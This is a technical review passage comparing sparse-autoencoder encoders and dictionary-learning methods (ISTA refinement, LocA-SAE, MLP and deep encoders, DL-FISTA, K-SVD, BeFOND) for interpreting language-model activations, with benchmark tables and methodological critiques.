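| Model and method | Reconstruction error (NMSE) | Dead latents | Splitting (ΔF1) | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, fully amortized | 1.499 | 0.307 | 0.053 | 0.225 |
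| Pythia, semi-amortized | 0.087 | 0.022 | 0.036 | 0.134 |
| Gemma, fully amortized | 0.341 | 0.102 | 0.032 | 0.923 |
| Gemma, semi-amortized | 0.236 | 0.086 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

NMSE is the squared error divided by a measure of the activations' overall size. ΔF1 is how much a probe's F1 score improves when the probe can use two latents for a concept instead of one. A large ΔF1 suggests the concept is split between the two latents. Lower values are better in every column, and the ISTA steps improved all eight results.

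The Pythia baseline looks broken. An NMSE above 1 means the reconstruction is worse than returning the same vector for every input, and a properly trained TopK autoencoder should do much better. The fall from 1.499 to 0.087 is therefore probably due more to the poor baseline than to a general weakness of amortized inference. The Gemma autoencoder has a more plausible error, and its reconstruction improved much less.

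The drop in dead latents also doesn't show that the revived latents are meaningful. A latent is dead when its row of the encoder matrix W never produces a value large enough to activate it. ISTA updates each latent using the dot product of its atom with the residual, so it can activate latents that the encoder never did. But the reconstruction error stops training an atom once its latent dies. Unless an extra loss kept training the atom, the revived latent may not represent anything in particular.

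### Can inference repair absorption?

Whether ISTA can remove absorption from a finished autoencoder depends on where the absorption is. In the earlier pig example, one atom combined the mammal and pig directions and reconstructed the whole activation. If the dictionary contains such an atom, activating the "mammal" latent would add to ISTA's penalty without improving the reconstruction.

ISTA can help if the dictionary keeps "mammal" and "pig" as separate atoms but the encoder wrongly switches off "mammal" for pigs. The residual then still contains the mammal direction, so the next steps turn the latent back on. But training is unlikely to produce this mistake, because leaving out "mammal" saves a latent but raises the error unless the "pig" atom has absorbed the mammal direction.

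The dictionary did not change, so the fall in absorption on Gemma from 0.923 to exactly zero is surprising. If it is real, nearly all the absorption in that autoencoder came from the encoder. The measure may also partly explain the fall. According to Paper Notes, it checks whether related latents fire when the main latent is inactive, so absorption might go uncounted if the main latent has even a very small positive value. On Pythia, absorption fell by less than half, which fits the mechanism better.

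These results are consistent with the test of MP-SAE on Gemma-2-2B, where the stronger encoder had more absorption than BatchTopK. MP-SAE used matching pursuit throughout training, so its atoms could adapt to reduce the number of steps needed. Sun and colleagues took their atoms from an ordinary autoencoder.

### More inference is not always better

Sun and colleagues followed ReLU and TopK autoencoders through training and found that some defects grew worse even as the average amortization gap fell. If the gap caused these defects, they should have shrunk with it. One ReLU autoencoder with a strong sparsity penalty had 35% dead latents and an absorption rate of 0.92 late in training. TopK reduced the number of dense latents, but its absorption and splitting still tended to rise with sparsity.

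Sun and colleagues conclude from this that a good average trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity doesn't guarantee clean latents. That is reasonable, but it also weakens the case for blaming absorption on the gap, because the sparsity penalty rewards absorption and per-sample inference minimises that penalty more successfully than the encoder does.

The number of ISTA steps gives a more direct test. In the semi-amortized results for a BatchTopK autoencoder, ten times as many steps changed the three reported measures as follows:

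| ISTA steps | NMSE | Dead latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.477 | 0.000 | 0.110 |
| 50 | 0.046 | 0.000 | 0.121 |

Reconstruction error fell by 90%, while absorption rose slightly. After the first few steps, getting closer to the best code for the objective evidently did not reduce absorption.

Vafaii and colleagues say that iterative inference has had mixed results on language models, citing Sun and colleagues and the MP-SAE test. The two studies do support different conclusions. In the results that Paper Notes lists, a few refinement steps improved every measure on both Pythia and Gemma, as the abstract claims. The list has no figures for the non-amortized method, and the BatchTopK results show little benefit from moving further towards it. The evidence is therefore stronger for refining the encoder's output in a few steps than for replacing the encoder.

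### LocA-SAE

Running ISTA on every activation is slow, so Sun and colleagues also propose a compromise called the Local Amortized SAE (LocA-SAE). It divides the latents into groups and gives each group its own encoder, while all groups share one dictionary.

The grouping uses angular variance. For latent j, one takes all the activations on which the latent fires, rescales each to length 1, and averages them to get a vector μⱼ. The angular variance is

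AVarⱼ = 1 − ‖μⱼ‖.

The angular variance is zero when the activations all point the same way, because μⱼ then has length 1. It approaches 1 when they point in many directions and partly cancel. Sun and colleagues treat a high angular variance as a sign that a latent responds to several unrelated things.

A latent with only one meaning can also have high angular variance. Suppose a feature accounts for 1% of the squared length of each activation on which it appears, and the rest points in random directions. If those activations are scaled to unit length, their average has a length of about 0.1, so the angular variance is about 0.9 even if the latent detects the feature perfectly. Angular variance therefore partly measures how weak a feature is compared with everything else in the activation.

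Training starts with an ordinary autoencoder. Its latents are then sorted by angular variance into eight groups, whose encoders start from the original weights. Fine-tuning applies TopK separately in each group. For example, limits of 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 allow 26 active latents in total.

On Pythia-160M, LocA-SAE had no dead latents, a ΔF1 of 0.013 and an absorption rate of 0.055, all better than the semi-amortized method's results. But its NMSE was 0.427, about five times that of the semi-amortized method. LocA-SAE needs no iterations after training.

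These gains probably do not come from less amortization. In a one-layer encoder, every latent already has its own row of weights. If each group's encoder is also a single linear map, dividing the rows among eight encoders does not let LocA-SAE compute anything new before the TopK step. The remaining differences are that latents compete only within their group and that the autoencoder receives extra training. To separate these effects, one could fine-tune the original TopK autoencoder for just as long, once with a single limit of 26 and once with the same eight limits on randomly chosen groups.

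## Multilayer perceptrons as encoders

Dividing the latents among several linear encoders, as LocA-SAE does, still leaves each latent with one dot product before the threshold. A hidden layer removes this limit. An encoder with one or more hidden layers is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and with one hidden layer of H units the autoencoder becomes

h = σ(W₁x + b₁)

z = f(W₂h + b₂)

x̂ = Dz

Here σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and f is the usual rule that makes the code sparse. The decoder is unchanged. Without σ, the matrices W₁ and W₂ would multiply out to a single matrix, so the encoder would have one layer again.

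Three hidden units are enough for the three atoms in the plane:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₁)

z₁ = h₁, z₂ = ReLU(1.414(h₃ − h₁)), z₃ = h₂

The middle latent equals 1.414 times the smaller of x₁ and x₂, so it depends on x₂ when x₁ is larger and on x₁ otherwise. A single row of W cannot switch between inputs this way. For x = (1.707, 0.707), where d₁ and d₂ are both active at strength 1, the code is (1, 1, 0), the same as with two LISTA layers.

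### How an MLP differs from an unrolled encoder

The unit h₃ only carries x₁ forward. The MLP needs it because its second layer receives only h, while every LISTA layer receives x.

An MLP produces a code only at its last layer and never computes a residual, so unlike coupled LISTA, it can't correct a mistake on a particular activation. Its weights also aren't tied to the dictionary. When training changes an atom, a coupled encoder changes too because it uses D in every correction, but an MLP has to learn the change separately.

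*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that one-layer encoders are not expressive enough, but uses an unrolled encoder instead of an MLP. Each step is a LISTA layer that keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values instead of applying a threshold. All the experiments use five steps, and the results varied little between three and ten steps.

The advantage of an MLP is that, with enough hidden units, it can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of activations. Under the conditions of the theorem by O'Neill and colleagues, the correct code is such a function because the restricted isometry property ensures that similar activations have similar codes. A wide enough MLP can therefore make the error arbitrarily small. The impossibility proof doesn't apply to MLPs because it requires the encoder to have only a linear map before the final nonlinearity. But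 the approximation argument doesn't establish how many hidden units are necessary or whether training will find the right weights.

### One direction, but many possible firing rules

With a linear decoder, latent j adds zⱼdⱼ to the reconstruction whenever it fires, no matter which encoder is used. So each latent still has one direction, dⱼ, which researchers can add to an activation or subtract from it.

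An MLP encoder makes it harder to tell when the latent fires. In a one-layer encoder, row w gives the direction that raises the latent for every activation, whereas in an MLP this direction depends on the activation. With ReLU hidden units, each combination of active units gives a different one-layer encoder, so a latent can fire on two separate groups of activations and on nothing between them.

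The reconstruction error limits this freedom. Let r be the part of x that the other latents leave unexplained. Firing latent j with strength c changes the squared error by

c² − 2c(dⱼ · r).

Firing latent j reduces the error only if dⱼ · r is positive and c is less than twice that value. So firing a latent whose direction is missing from r does not reduce the error.

But several codes may reconstruct an activation equally well. The activation (1, 1) equals d₁ + d₃ and also 1.414d₂. If TopK allows two latents and the loss has no other sparsity penalty, an MLP could use the first code for short activations along the diagonal and the second for long ones without increasing the loss. Someone inspecting the latents would then see features appear and disappear as the activation's length changed.

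### Synthetic data with three settings

O'Neill and colleagues tested MLP encoders on 8-dimensional activations built from 16 atoms, with exactly three active at a time. They drew the active atoms' strengths from a standard normal distribution and added Gaussian noise. Without noise, the correct code is recoverable in principle as long as every set of six atoms is linearly independent.

In the first setting, the encoders were trained on the true codes, with a loss of 1 minus the cosine similarity between predicted and true code. This tests only whether an architecture can learn the mapping. In the second, the decoder was the true dictionary, and the encoders learned from the reconstruction error. In the third, each method learned both the codes and the dictionary from 1,024 training examples and was tested on another 1,024, with five runs of 100,000 steps each.

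Both per-sample methods used gradient descent. Sparse coding learned its own dictionary, while inference-time optimisation started from the one-layer encoder's codes.

| Setting and measure | MLP against one-layer encoder | Per-sample inference |
|---|---|---|
| Known codes, MCC of codes | About 0.1 higher with 1,024 hidden units | Not applicable |
| Known dictionary, MCC of codes | Nearly 10% higher | Inference-time optimisation had the highest MCC |
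| Both unknown, MCC of codes | Slightly higher | Sparse coding was over 10% above all other methods |
| Both unknown, MCC of atoms | About 10% higher | Sparse coding was about 10% above the one-layer encoder |

With known codes, wider MLPs scored higher, reaching an MCC of about 0.6. With the known dictionary, the best MCC was about 0.75, and MLPs with 32 and 256 hidden units ended at similar levels. The lower scores with known codes are odd, since those encoders were trained on the correct codes, but the two settings used different losses, so their scores are not directly comparable. The signs of the strengths may also matter, because a normal distribution makes half of them negative and an encoder that ends in ReLU cannot output negative values.

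The results with both unknown are the most relevant to language models. In that setting, the MLP had almost no advantage in finding codes, although it learned better atoms. When O'Neill and colleagues varied the numbers of sources, measurements and active features, the MLP and the one-layer encoder recovered codes about equally well, though the MLP did slightly better with more measurements. Sparse coding beat the one-layer encoder almost everywhere.

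They also tried a more realistic distribution in which some features were more common and stronger than others. When the codes were known, the MLPs' MCC rose to about 0.8. When both the codes and the dictionary were unknown, scores fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6, and sparse coding still led, but by less.

All of these implementations were basic. The one-layer encoder used a penalty on ‖z‖₁, and O'Neill and colleagues leave comparisons with TopK and JumpReLU to future work. A standard scikit-learn dictionary-learning routine, which solves the penalised problem for each activation much more accurately, beat all of their implementations. The experiments therefore don't show how an MLP would compare with a well-tuned modern autoencoder.

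### The compute needed to overtake the one-layer encoder

With known codes, every MLP passed the one-layer encoder's final MCC after about the same total floating-point operations (FLOPs), whatever its width. Wider networks needed fewer training steps but more FLOPs per step. For the small problem, the paper marks this crossover on a graph without giving a number.

By the paper's formulas, training an MLP with 1,024 hidden units takes about 113 times as many operations per example as training the one-layer encoder. To infer 16 strengths from 8 numbers, the MLP uses 24,576 weights and the one-layer encoder uses 128. The extra computation can be worthwhile only if the one-layer encoder has stopped improving, as it had here.

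O'Neill and colleagues also ran a larger experiment with 1,000 sources, 200 measurements and 20 active features, again with known codes. They trained for 20,000 steps on 500,000 examples, with MLPs of 256, 512 and 1,024 hidden units. The MLPs' lead was slightly larger than in the small problem, and all three overtook the one-layer encoder at about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs.

The reported crossover is hard to reproduce. With the stated batch size of 1,024, the paper's formulas give about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs for the widest MLP's entire training run, which is less than the crossover value. The plot may use a different number of examples per step, which would change the absolute number but not the finding that the three widths crossed at the same point.

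The shared crossover mainly shows that the different MLPs learned at similar rates per unit of compute. O'Neill and colleagues take it as a sign of a fundamental limit in the one-layer architecture, but the one-layer encoder's plateau is better evidence for such a limit.

### An MLP encoder on GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues trained a one-layer autoencoder and one with an MLP encoder on a real language model, using the 768-dimensional activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. The training data was 406 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Both autoencoders had 16,896 latents and the same ‖z‖₁ penalty, and the MLP had 4,224 hidden units.

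| Measure | One-layer encoder | MLP encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised squared error | 0.062 | 0.051 |
| L0 | 39.55 | 40.20 |
| Dead latents | 71% | 66% |

At almost the same L0, the MLP's error was 18% lower. Better inference is one explanation, but the MLP also had more live latents (about 5,700 compared with 4,900) and almost six times as many encoder weights. A one-layer autoencoder with a wider dictionary and the same total number of weights would have been a useful control. Most latents in both autoencoders were dead, so the baseline was weak.

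For the interpretability test, the researchers randomly picked 200 latents from each autoencoder, choosing only among those that fired on the test text. GPT-4 wrote a description of each latent from the ten examples on which it fired most strongly and the output tokens that its atom most promoted and suppressed. These tokens can be found because the decoder is linear, so each latent has one direction that can be multiplied by the language model's output matrix. A second instance of GPT-4 used the description to judge which of ten new examples activated the latent (five did), and the researchers calculated an F1 score from its answers.

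The two distributions of F1 scores were similar. Descriptions scored 1 for both an MLP latent that fired on "than" in comparisons and a one-layer autoencoder latent that fired on "first" in "first come, first served". An earlier version of the paper describes the MLP's interpretability as similar to the one-layer autoencoder's, while the abstract of O'Neill and colleagues' 2025 conference version says that more expressive encoders achieve "greater interpretability". The experiment described here supports only the earlier claim.

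### Adding layers on both sides

*Deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too* (Abraham, 2025) adds ordinary hidden layers to both the encoder and the decoder. With a nonlinear decoder, a latent's effect on the reconstruction depends on which other latents are active, so each latent is no longer guaranteed to have a single direction, or atom, that can be added or subtracted.

The main comparison used activations from after layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 latents, of which TopK kept 128, and 7.5 billion training tokens. Abraham tried three depths:

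- No extra layers.
- One extra layer of 1,536 units on each side.
- Two extra layers on each side, with 1,536 and 3,072 units in the encoder and the reverse order in the decoder.

In a separate test with fewer latents, the autoencoder with one extra layer in both the encoder and the decoder reconstructed better than the ordinary one at the same sparsity. Abraham expected this because the deeper network can represent more functions.

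An automated pipeline built by the research group EleutherAI produced the interpretability scores. The detection score measures whether a language model can use a description of a latent to predict if the latent fires anywhere in a passage. The fuzzing score measures whether the model can identify the words on which the latent fires. Both deep autoencoders scored slightly higher than the ordinary one on detection and at least as high on fuzzing.

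Abraham thought this result would be unlikely if superposition fully explained why sparse autoencoders work, since one might expect extra nonlinear layers to mix the features up again. But he also offered an explanation that fits superposition, in which the encoder's extra layers group features that tend to occur together and the decoder's layers separate them. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

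Deeper autoencoders also tended to have more dead latents, which Abraham defined as latents that had not fired in the last 1.5 million inputs. The EleutherAI pipeline leaves these out of its averages. If extra depth mainly kills latents that are hard to describe, the average score could rise without any remaining latent becoming easier to describe. Abraham therefore did not claim that deep autoencoders were more interpretable. He later reported that a small penalty on the spread of the latents' average values before TopK almost eliminated dead latents, but he gave no new interpretability scores.

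He had also tried an MLP in the encoder alone, as O'Neill and colleagues did. He dropped it early because its dead latents responded differently to changes in the design, so the study has no interpretability results for it.

### What automated interpretability can show

An arbitrary firing rule should be hard to describe in a sentence, so similar scores for MLP and one-layer encoders are some evidence that most MLP latents follow describable rules, at least on the examples that activate them strongly. The scores are less informative about small differences between the encoders. In the test by O'Neill and colleagues, a judge that marked every example as activating would have an F1 of 0.67. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two averages, each over 200 latents, would have a standard error of 0.02.

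The choice of non-activating examples also affects the score. Suppose a latent fires on "first" only in "first come, first served". If none of the non-activating examples contains "first", the description "fires on the word first" gets a perfect score despite being wrong. A developer who works with EleutherAI's pipeline raised this problem in reply to Abraham and proposed using non-activating examples that resemble the activating ones. This would be especially useful for testing MLPs, which can learn complicated exceptions that a simple description misses.

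Even an accurate description of a latent doesn't show that the language model computed the property described. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found similar automated interpretability scores for latents from trained transformers and from transformers with random weights. A random transformer's activations still carry information about the input text, which may be enough to produce latents that can be described. O'Neill and colleagues mention two common criticisms of strong encoders, that their latents may be harder to interpret and that the model may not use them, but their scores address only the first.

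Other standard measures may not be sensitive enough to settle the comparison. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders in which either the encoder or the decoder was frozen during training. In sparse probing with five latents, these scored only 3–8% below fully trained autoencoders. If freezing the encoder makes so little difference to the score, the benefit of an extra hidden layer could easily fail to show up.

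### A deeper encoder tested by intervention

Later studies of MLP encoders rarely isolate the effect of depth. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) paired four-layer encoders with linear decoders on synthetic data, but did not design that test to compare them with one-layer encoders.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, tested a hidden layer separately. They wanted to stop an image generator from drawing a chosen object by suppressing the latents associated with that object. Their encoder has one hidden layer, as wide as the activation, and uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. TopK and a linear decoder follow. They also added a contrastive loss, which uses labels to make codes for the same concept similar and codes for different concepts dissimilar.

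The table gives the results for removing objects. The first column of scores measures how reliably the target disappeared, and the next two measure how well the generator preserved other objects and artistic styles.

| Autoencoder | Target removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer encoder | 58.1% | 96.7% | 97.5% | 84.1% |
| Hidden layer only | 47.6% | 96.7% | 97.5% | 80.6% |
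| Contrastive loss only | 83.8% | 95.2% | 91.6% | 90.2% |
| Both | 95.6% | 96.5% | 93.5% | 95.2% |

The hidden layer made removal less reliable on its own, but raised the average by five points when combined with the contrastive loss. Training on reconstruction alone probably did little to make the encoder keep concepts in separate latents, so the extra capacity was used for something else. The labels helped separate the concepts, but researchers don't have labels for most features of a language model.

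## Learning the dictionary with iterative inference

In the image-generation experiment, a deeper encoder helped only after a different training objective gave it something useful to learn. Training matters for iterative encoders too, because it must produce both a dictionary and codes, which depend on each other.

### How codes and atoms affect each other

The three atoms in the plane show how wrong codes can damage a dictionary. Suppose training has found the correct atoms, and TopK with k = 2 and tied weights encodes x = d₁ + d₂ = (1.707, 0.707). As before, it returns 1.707 for both latents instead of 1, so the residual is (−1.207, −0.5). A gradient step adds a multiple of this residual to both atoms. After rescaling to length 1, d₁ and d₂ have turned slightly away from each other and are no longer correct. With the true code (1, 1, 0), the residual would be zero and neither atom would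 move.

Training can shrink the encoder's weights so that it doesn't overshoot on average. But the interference depends on which features occur together, so some combinations will still produce misleading gradients.

Wrong atoms in turn limit inference. Suppose the second atom is learned at 30 degrees, (0.866, 0.5), instead of 45. No single latent can then reconstruct the activation d₂ = (0.707, 0.707). The exact nonnegative code with the smallest ‖z‖₁ uses the wrong atom at strength 0.816 and d₃ at 0.299, so even perfect inference activates d₃, a feature that isn't present.

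### Three ways to train

The first way to learn the dictionary is to backpropagate through the encoder's unrolled steps, as LISTA and MP-SAE do. The gradient then includes each atom's effect on the codes. Training has to store the intermediate results of every step, which limits the number of steps.

The second way alternates between inferring sparse codes with a solver and updating the dictionary. The update needs no gradient through the solver. When the code minimizes the objective, a small change in the code has no first-order effect on the objective's value, so the gradient with respect to the dictionary comes only from the dictionary's direct effect. This holds only if the solver has nearly converged. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use FISTA as the solver and call the method DL-FISTA (dictionary learning with FISTA).

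K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published in 2006, also alternates, but it updates one atom at a time:

1. Find sparse codes for all the activations with the current dictionary.
2. For atom j, take the activations whose codes use it and subtract the contributions of all the other atoms.
3. Replace atom j and its strengths with the single direction and set of strengths that best fit what remains. A singular value decomposition gives the exact answer.
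4. Do the same for every other atom, then return to step 1.

The third way has no encoder weights and uses explicit formulas for both inference and learning. BeFOND, which Vafaii and colleagues introduced in October 2026, works this way. It still alternates between updating the codes and updating the dictionary, but both updates come from one probabilistic objective, and it doesn't backpropagate through the inference steps.

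### New combinations of familiar features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether an encoder still works when familiar features appear in new combinations. In their smallest example, three features share two dimensions. The training data contains features 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. The test data contains only features 1 and 3 together.

The three atoms point in widely spread directions, so each pair covers its own sector of the plane and every activation has a unique code. Sparse coding recovered the missing pair, but the autoencoder did not, even with full supervision. Its encoder had received no training examples in the missing pair's sector. Adding a hidden layer of 256 units made the codes nearly perfect on the training pairs, but the encoder still encoded every test activation with one of those pairs.

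The larger experiments use random dictionaries and codes with a fixed number of active features, usually ten, whose strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With 100 features, for example, feature 1 occurs only with features from the first half of the list in training and only with features from the second half in the test. A classifier must decide from the code whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5.

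FISTA could solve the task when given the true dictionary, at every size Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested, from 50 to 10,000 features. This oracle's MCC never fell below 0.95 on familiar combinations or 0.83 on new ones, and its classification accuracy on new combinations was about 97%.

DL-FISTA, which had to learn its atoms, reached about 92% accuracy on new combinations with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear classifier on the raw activations. With 10,000 features, its MCC fell to about 0.3, although its results on familiar and new combinations were still similar. The autoencoders' codes gave no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

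Accuracy on one label is weak evidence that the features have been recovered. At 10,000 features, a supervised linear readout still predicted the label well, but its MCC was below 0.1.

More data helped DL-FISTA much more than the autoencoders. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, its MCC rose from about 0.5 at 100 training examples to 0.98 at 1,000. ReLU and TopK autoencoders levelled off at 0.35–0.45 even with 100,000 examples, and JumpReLU's MCC fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

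### Testing the encoder and dictionary separately

To find the cause, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each autoencoder's dictionary and ran FISTA with it, starting either from zero or from the encoder's code. After 100 iterations, both gave the same result, as they should for a convex objective.

For most autoencoders, the new codes were hardly better than the old ones. The MCC stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, while DL-FISTA with its own dictionary reached 0.75–0.95 on the smaller problems. Changing the penalty λ helped modestly at best. With 5,000 features, the best setting raised the MCC from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some autoencoders, still far below the oracle's.

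The atoms had roughly the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between learned and true atoms, and the precision with which TopK selected latents:

| Measure | 100 features | 5,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| DL-FISTA, similarity of atoms | above 0.9 | about 0.25 |
| TopK, similarity of atoms | 0.93 | 0.2–0.35 |
| TopK, precision of active latents | 0.49 | 0.03 |

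Captions elsewhere in the paper list TopK's similarity as above 0.9 and its precision and recall as balanced at about 0.5 across sizes, so its values at 5,000 features are uncertain. ReLU and JumpReLU were worse at selecting latents. With 5,000 features, ten of them active, they activated about 120 and 300 latents, and fewer than 1% of these were correct.

The main conclusion of the full paper is that the dictionary limits performance more than the encoder does. TopK at 100 features is an important exception. Running FISTA on its dictionary gave an MCC of about 0.87 on new combinations, while TopK's own codes scored no more than 0.45 at this size in the experiment on the amount of data. The dictionary was good, but the encoder seems to have lost about half of what was recoverable.

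Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the opposite diagnosis in the abstract printed in the conference proceedings. They call the amortization gap the main source of error and state that per-sample inference substantially improves results on new combinations, even with an autoencoder's dictionary. The paper's appendix partly supports this, with consistent improvements from replacing the encoder. The detailed experiments suggest that the encoder was the main obstacle for TopK on small problems, while the dictionary was the main obstacle for the other autoencoders and on large problems.

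The sweep also used only 5,000 training examples at every dictionary size, so it didn't test whether large dictionaries are hard to learn when data is plentiful. With ten features active per example, each feature appears about 500 times on average in a dictionary of 100, but only five times in a dictionary of 10,000. DL-FISTA's decline may therefore come largely from a lack of examples, especially since extra data helped it so much at 100 features.

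An autoencoder's dictionary can still be a useful starting point. With 100 features, DL-FISTA initialised with TopK's atoms improved from an MCC of 0.87 to 0.94 in five rounds of dictionary updates. With random atoms, it started at 0.30 and needed about 50 rounds to reach the same level. With 5,000 features or more, the advantage disappeared.

### DL-FISTA on language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also trained DL-FISTA on two language models. For each of eight text-classification datasets, they trained a logistic classifier on the codes. The Gemma-2-2B dictionary had 16,384 latents and the Pythia-70M dictionary had 2,048. The table gives the mean accuracy over the datasets and three random seeds:

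| Input to the classifier | Gemma-2-2B | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| DL-FISTA code | 95.79% | 92.38% |
| Autoencoder code (TopK on Gemma) | 94.63% | 92.21% |
| Raw activations | 95.62% | 92.21% |

On Gemma, DL-FISTA beat TopK on all eight datasets, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points, and beat the raw activations on six. But its average lead over the raw activations was only 0.17 points on each model. On Pythia, where each test set has 1,000 examples, that is about 14 more correct answers out of 8,000, and the raw-activation score varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.16 points.

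A later corrigendum changed how the paper presents the Gemma results but did not change its claims. It replaced standard deviations with standard errors, added the missing error values for the raw activations and corrected the highlighting. With three seeds, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by about 1.7, so the same results now look more precise.

The classifier could use the whole code, so these scores measure how much information the code retains. They don't show whether individual latents match concepts, which is what researchers want from a dictionary. The dictionaries for Pythia were also trained on only 50,000 tokens, compared with 500 million for the standard SAEBench autoencoders. The experiment shows that DL-FISTA can run at this scale without losing useful information. It doesn't test new combinations of features, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations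 of concepts in natural text.

### Inference in BeFOND

In Vafaii and colleagues' BeFOND, each feature is either present or absent, and the length of its atom sets its strength. The code contains the probability rᵢ that latent i is present, and inference adjusts the log-odds uᵢ = log(rᵢ/(1 − rᵢ)).

The objective is called the variational free energy. It adds the expected reconstruction error to a penalty for moving the probabilities away from a prior, which says how common each feature is. If the noise has variance 1 in every direction, uᵢ changes at the rate

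dᵢ · x − ½‖dᵢ‖² − Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ) − β(uᵢ − sᵢ).

The first term is the usual dot product with the activation. The second acts as a threshold that is higher for longer atoms. The sum subtracts the interference expected from the other latents, so two atoms with positive overlap suppress each other. The last term pulls the log-odds back towards their prior value sᵢ, with a strength set by β.

The sum plays the same role as in ISTA, except that it weights each overlap by a probability instead of a strength. Vafaii and colleagues worked through a small example with the wet lawn from their argument about one-layer encoders. Rain adds 2 to the lawn's wetness and 3 to the roof's, while a sprinkler adds 2 to the lawn's and nothing to the roof's. Each has a prior probability of 10%. The lawn reading is always 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.05.

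| Method | Sprinkler, roof reading 1.5 | Sprinkler, roof reading 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 29.2% | 3.3% |
| BeFOND | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Fitted one-projection encoder | 13.9% | 6.4% |

When the roof reading rises, BeFOND's probability of rain goes from 22.9% to 97.4%, an increase of 0.745. The overlap between the two atoms, divided by the noise variance, is 3.63. The sprinkler's log-odds therefore fall by 3.63 × 0.745 = 2.70 even though its own evidence has not changed. They go from −1.21 to −3.92, which corresponds to a probability of 2.0%.

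This example keeps the prior fixed, but the version used in the experiments replaces sᵢ with the current uᵢ after each step. Later steps therefore no longer pull the estimates back towards the original prior. Repeating this on one activation counts the same evidence several times, so the final probabilities should tend towards 0 or 1 and can't be read as calibrated estimates.

BeFOND also uses natural gradients, which rescale each step according to how much it changes the probabilities. An ordinary gradient for uᵢ contains the factor rᵢ(1 − rᵢ). At a probability of 1%, this factor makes the step about 100 times smaller, so an almost inactive latent responds slowly even to strong evidence. The natural gradient removes the factor.

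### Learning rare features

Rare features cause a similar problem in dictionary learning. If a feature occurs in a fraction p of the activations and no other feature interferes, the average gradient for its atom is proportional to p, so the same error takes longer to correct in the atom of a rarer feature.

BeFOND's learning rule compensates for this. After inference, let M be the batch average of xrᵀ, and let E be the matrix of averages that records how often each pair of latents is active together, including each latent with itself. The ordinary gradient step for the dictionary is proportional to M − DE. The best dictionary for these codes is D* = ME⁻¹, so multiplying the step by E⁻¹ gives

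(M − DE)E⁻¹ = D* − D.

Every atom then moves the same fraction of the way to its best value, however rare it is. BeFOND instead multiplies by the inverse of the corresponding matrix under the prior, so the compensation is exact only when the two matrices match. Vafaii and colleagues prove the result assuming that the matrices match and the codes are held fixed.

In their SynthSAEBench experiments, the features' base probabilities range from 0.0005 to 0.4, a ratio of 800. By their analysis, the slowest direction would therefore take at least 800 times as long as the fastest with the ordinary gradient. Adam, the optimizer used to train most sparse autoencoders, reduces this gap, but the factor is still at least 28 in a simplified version of the problem.

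K-SVD avoids the same slowdown differently, by moving each atom straight to its best direction on the activations that use it. Both methods still need examples of each feature. The rarest SynthSAEBench feature occurs about once in a batch of 2,048 activations, so the estimate of its best direction is noisy.

### BeFOND on synthetic data

Vafaii and colleagues ran SynthSAEBench with 16,384 latents, one for each true feature. They trained each method on about 200 million examples. The table shows the MCC of the atoms, the F1 score over all features and over the rarest quarter, and the number of dead latents. The improved versions use techniques such as reviving dead latents and lowering the learning rate at the end of training. Their results come from a single seed, while the other results are averages over three.

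| Method | MCC | F1 | F1, rarest quarter | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.483 | 0.326 | 0.187 | 8,092 |
| BatchTopK | 0.536 | 0.445 | 0.298 | 1,672 |
| Matryoshka | 0.583 | 0.546 | 0.405 | 5,159 |
| Improved JumpReLU | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.729 | 367 |
| Improved Matryoshka | 0.841 | 0.835 | 0.846 | 495 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.813 | 0.783 | 0.824 | 2 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.784 | 0.848 | 0.726 | 570 |
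| BeFOND | 0.898 | 0.970 | 0.952 | 0–1 |

BeFOND did best on every measure. But a better training recipe raised the plain JumpReLU autoencoder's MCC from 0.483 to 0.861 without changing its one-layer encoder, which closed most of the gap. The fair comparison is with the improved versions, which BeFOND still clearly beats, particularly in F1.

Matching pursuit did surprisingly well with only 4,096 latents in the same 768 dimensions. Its MCC was about 0.71, slightly below BatchTopK's 0.73 and Matryoshka's 0.76. Its weakness on this benchmark may therefore depend partly on having too few latents for all the features.

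A second experiment kept 4,096 latents and increased superposition by reducing the number of dimensions. From 1,536 dimensions to 384, BeFOND's MCC fell only from 0.81 to 0.80, and matching pursuit's from 0.71 to 0.70. BatchTopK's fell from 0.73 at 768 dimensions to 0.62 at 384, and Matryoshka's from 0.76 to 0.62. Methods that account for other active latents were evidently less affected by overlap.

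The researchers then removed the interaction between latents from BeFOND's inference and kept the learning rate, β and atom lengths the same. At 256 dimensions, the MCC was 0.281 without any interaction and 0.686 with only the suppressive part. With only the excitatory part, through which negatively overlapping atoms excite each other, the MCC was 0.283 and almost every latent was active. This MCC compares atoms, so the test shows directly that better inference during training can produce a better dictionary, though it used only one seed.

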